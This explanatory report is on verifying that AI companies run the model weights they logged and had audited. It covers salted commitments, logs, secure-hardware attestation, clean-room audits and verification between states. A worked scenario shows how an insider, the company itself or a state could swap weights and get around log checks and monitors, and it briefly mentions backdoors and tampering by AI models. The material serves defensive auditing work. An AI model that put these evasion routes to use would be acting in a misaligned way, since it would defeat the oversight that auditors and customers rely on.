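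## What could a company log about weights it keeps secret, and who would check?

A company can log a commitment to its secret weights without revealing them. This ties the company to one particular file, but doesn't show what the file contains or whether the service is running it. Someone still has to compare the log with the running service. Neither California's law on advanced AI nor the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies requires this comparison.

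### A salted hash

An ordinary hash doesn't reveal a model's weights, because nobody can guess billions of numbers, but anyone who already has a copy of the weights can use the hash to identify them. A thief could prove to a buyer that stolen weights are genuine, and a customer could discover that two products with different names run the same file. Short records are easier to work out from their hashes. If a company logs the hash of a whole-number safety-test score from 0 to 100, a reader can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches.

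To prevent this, the company adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

commitment = HASH(salt || hash of the weights)

The company hashes the weights once, and each new commitment then requires hashing only 64 bytes. To open a commitment for an auditor, the company discloses the salt and lets the auditor hash the weights.

In the toy arithmetic (3 times the left number plus 7 times the right, keeping the last two digits), weights with the hash 31 and a salt of 58 give the commitment 91, because 3 × 58 + 7 × 31 = 391. Someone who sees only 91 learns nothing about the weights, since every two-digit hash gives 91 with some salt. The same property would let a dishonest company switch to altered weights with the hash 34 and claim that the salt had been 51, because 3 × 51 + 7 × 34 is also 391. With SHA-256, the company would have to find a collision to do this.

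Salted entries still reveal how many versions the company has and when it approved each one, perhaps weeks before it announced a release. The company could hide both by publishing one root hash a day for a tree that always has 1,024 places, and filling the unused places with dummies. An inclusion proof would take ten hashes, or 320 bytes, whether the company had used three places or 900. But an insider could hide a commitment to altered weights among the dummies, so the company would have to be able to open every dummy for its auditor.

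### What to put on record

A name such as "Model 4.5" can refer to different weights on different days. If the company included a cryptographic commitment to the weights in the model's name, any change to the weights would change the name. The company could also run its safety tests on secure hardware and log a fixed record of the questions, the complete answers and the machine's attestation, which would make it hard to delete bad answers later. It could deposit a copy of the weights with a third party and promise to release them at a set point, such as when public models had overtaken the model in every dangerous ability. Anyone could then check the weights against the old commitments and repeat the tests.

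*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every answer. The company signs the hash of its weights, then signs a record that links this hash to a key for one deployment. The deployment uses that key to sign each answer together with a hash of the customer's question. The customer could keep the signed answer as evidence that the company gave it.

The signature is weaker evidence of which weights produced the answer. Unless secure hardware controls the key, a dishonest company can attach the genuine hash to an answer from altered weights. Customers also get the public keys from the company's own website, and the company could show a different key to one targeted customer. The draft doesn't put those keys in a public log. It also numbers the answers, which could reveal how busy the service is. The draft expired on 2 October 2026.

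A commitment is of little use to a later investigator if the weights no longer exist. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot check this. A technique called proof of retrievability could help. A checker picks random blocks of the stored file, and the company returns a short proof that it still has them, without revealing their contents. Testing 299 random blocks would give a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the blocks were missing. Storing a multi-terabyte model costs only a few hundred dollars a year. However, a company could register and preserve a file full of zeros, so an auditor has to examine the original file.

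### Auditors and rival states

Customers learn little from safety tests if the company later runs different weights. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The workshop's overview singles out proof of which model version is running as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Companies also have a reason to want such proof, because it could expose an insider who tampers with a model after release.

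An auditor can test the weights without taking them away. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a "clean room" built on the secure hardware of their company, Tinfoil. The AI company supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and an attestation shows both sides what ran. Only the agreed results leave the machine. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Recording the model's internal calculations took 33% to 38% longer with the hardware's protection on. That seems acceptable for an occasional audit, and ordinary use slows by about 5% to 7%.

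Rival states would not trust each other's chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a government may be colluding with all its domestic companies. The proposed system would work like this:

1. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash the traffic and send the other state only signed hashes.
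2. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic itself.
3. The other state later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated system, which repeats the calculations and reports only agreed facts, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Cankaya wants this to cost less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after a few years of serious effort.

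A mismatch can come from a fault rather than cheating. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes one bit. The two sides need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because the system deters nobody if a cheat can blame every one on a fault, and the agreement will soon collapse if every fault counts as cheating. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a small example from within one company, which now signs all its internal token traffic. The checks have caught one extremely rare fault, which Anthropic describes as benign.

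### An overnight deployment

The start-up now keeps its translation model's weights secret and runs the model on attested servers. Following three recommendations from Banerjee and Aarne, it requires several people to approve each deployment, records the approvals and tests, and regularly uses software to compare the running weights with a reference hash. Protected software on each server hashes the weights, adds the salt and reports the resulting commitment.

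| Time | Event | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 15:00 | An outside auditor tests the weights, which have the hash 31 | None yet |
| Monday, 16:00 | Two employees and the auditor sign a log entry made with the salt 58 | 91 |
| Monday, 17:00 | The servers load the weights and report their commitment | 91 |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | An engineer loads altered weights with the hash 34 | 12 |
| Tuesday, 02:01 | Customers' software and the auditor's monitor look for 12 in the log and do not find it | No match |

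That night, the comparison between the servers' report and the log fails, although the log's own proofs all succeed because nobody has altered the log. Customers' software refuses to connect, and the monitor alerts the auditor and the start-up's security team. The engineer may be able to switch off the start-up's alarm, but not the auditor's.

Without secure hardware, the start-up might hash the files on its servers once a day. If the engineer puts the genuine weights back at 06:00, a daily check at 09:00 would miss the swap. A check at a random time has a 17% chance (4 in 24) of falling within the four hours of the swap. Hourly checks would catch it, but each could take half an hour on a model of over two terabytes.

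The engineer could also load an old version with a known flaw. The comparison would still succeed, because that version has a genuine log entry. To block this, the start-up has to log when it withdraws old versions, and customers' software has to check for withdrawals.

**The engineer can also approve entries.** The engineer logs the altered weights with a new salt, 20, which gives 98. The servers report 98, customers' software finds it in the log, and no automatic alarm sounds. The entry itself is now the evidence, because it appeared at two in the morning without a test. The auditor will notice if its monitor compares every new entry with its list of tested versions. Customers' software can go further and accept only entries that the auditor has signed. Requiring two employees to approve each entry would also stop the engineer, but an executive might be able to override that rule.

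**The company is the attacker.** The start-up controls the approvals, the salt and its own alarms. If it also controls the software that reports the commitment, it can report 91 all night while running any weights it likes. Customers then need evidence the company cannot fabricate, such as a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of the kind FlashProve produces. The start-up could also log the altered weights as a minor update that needs no new test. Only the auditor could object, and the start-up may be paying the auditor. If the start-up altered the weights before Monday's test, every later comparison would succeed.

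A state could compel both the company and the auditor. The auditor would sign the entry for the altered weights and be forbidden to say why. Customers' software would accept the entry, witnesses would countersign the log as usual, and the public would see an entry that looks like all the others. If customers' software also required the signature of an auditor in another country, the state would need that auditor's help too. Otherwise, the substitution may be discovered only if someone later opens the commitment.

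A government can also pressure a company without a secret order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June 2026. The dispute shows how much a company can lose by opposing its government, though nothing suggests that it involved altered weights.

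### Who could judge an entry?

Google could immediately recognise a false certificate for google.com, but a commitment to secret weights looks like random bytes. Only someone who knows the salt and can hash the weights can tell which weights it represents. Although this is a serious objection to logging secret weights, several groups can still make useful comparisons.

| Who checks | What they can compare | Main weakness |
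|---|---|---|
| The company's security team | Log entries and internal approvals | Executives can overrule it |
| An outside auditor | Log entries and the weights it tested | The company may pay it, and a state may silence it |
| One customer | The server's report and the log | The customer cannot tell what an entry contains |
| Several customers together | The commitments each of them receives | Different versions may be legitimate |
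| Researchers and journalists | The timing of entries and any missing auditor signatures | They cannot examine the weights |

The auditor is the only outsider in the table who can connect an entry to actual weights, so somebody has to pay it to keep watching after the first test. Customers' software can do the routine comparisons. Leaving the monitoring to whoever is interested would risk repeating the Cloudflare and jabber.ru cases.

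Companies might also object that they update their models too often for this to be practical. Logging would take little storage, since twenty updates a day would make 7,300 entries a year, or less than a megabyte at Sigsum's 128 bytes each. Testing is harder, because no auditor can thoroughly examine 20 versions a day. Letting minor updates inherit an earlier test result would save work, but it could miss a backdoor added in a minor update. A reasonable compromise would be to test major versions fully, run a short set of tests on the rest, and pick a few of those at random for a full examination.

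With FlashProve, the company has to keep publishing new commitments to the same weights, which also makes real changes hard to spot. Song's design uses a single commitment that does not run out, so a new one would normally mean new weights.

Some companies run many versions at once, including adapters for particular customers and experiments on random groups of users. They could put all the versions in one tree and give each customer an inclusion proof. This would keep the versions private, but an altered model served to a victim would look like another variant. A company could offer a standard version with a single commitment that all its users could compare, but customers who chose a special version would get weaker protection.

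Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who may open the commitments than to object to the log itself. A salted commitment reveals nothing about the weights, and dummy entries can hide the release schedule. Opening the commitments in a clean room reduces the risk of leaking secrets, though the company still has to trust the hardware.

### What the rules require in late 2026

California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing substitution. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says large developers must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They do not have to publish a commitment or show which weights they are running. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that they may redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets and security.

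*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised modification of weights that results in death or injury. A swap that the company catches before anyone is hurt would not meet that part of the definition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

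According to METR's (2025) summary, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies for a framework with a "high-level description" of how they assess and reduce serious risks. A company could describe an integrity check in that framework without giving outsiders a way to repeat it.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gives outside auditors a formal role. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could compare the tested weights with the running ones, but the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

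A June 2026 US executive order invites companies to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* says that nothing in the programme is mandatory. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the confidential framework behind these reviews. While the framework stays confidential, the public cannot tell whether anyone checks that the released model is the one the government tested.

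Security standards mostly concern what a company does internally. RAND's SL3, which is also voluntary, adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to address 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets the higher target of withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company could protect its weights very well under either standard and still give customers no way to check what it runs.

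Of the commitments companies have made, Anthropic's are the most relevant to substitution. According to its roadmap, by October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of tampering by people or AI models. These records could expose the engineer in the overnight example. They would protect customers less against Anthropic itself, because the roadmap does not promise to publish them. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access.
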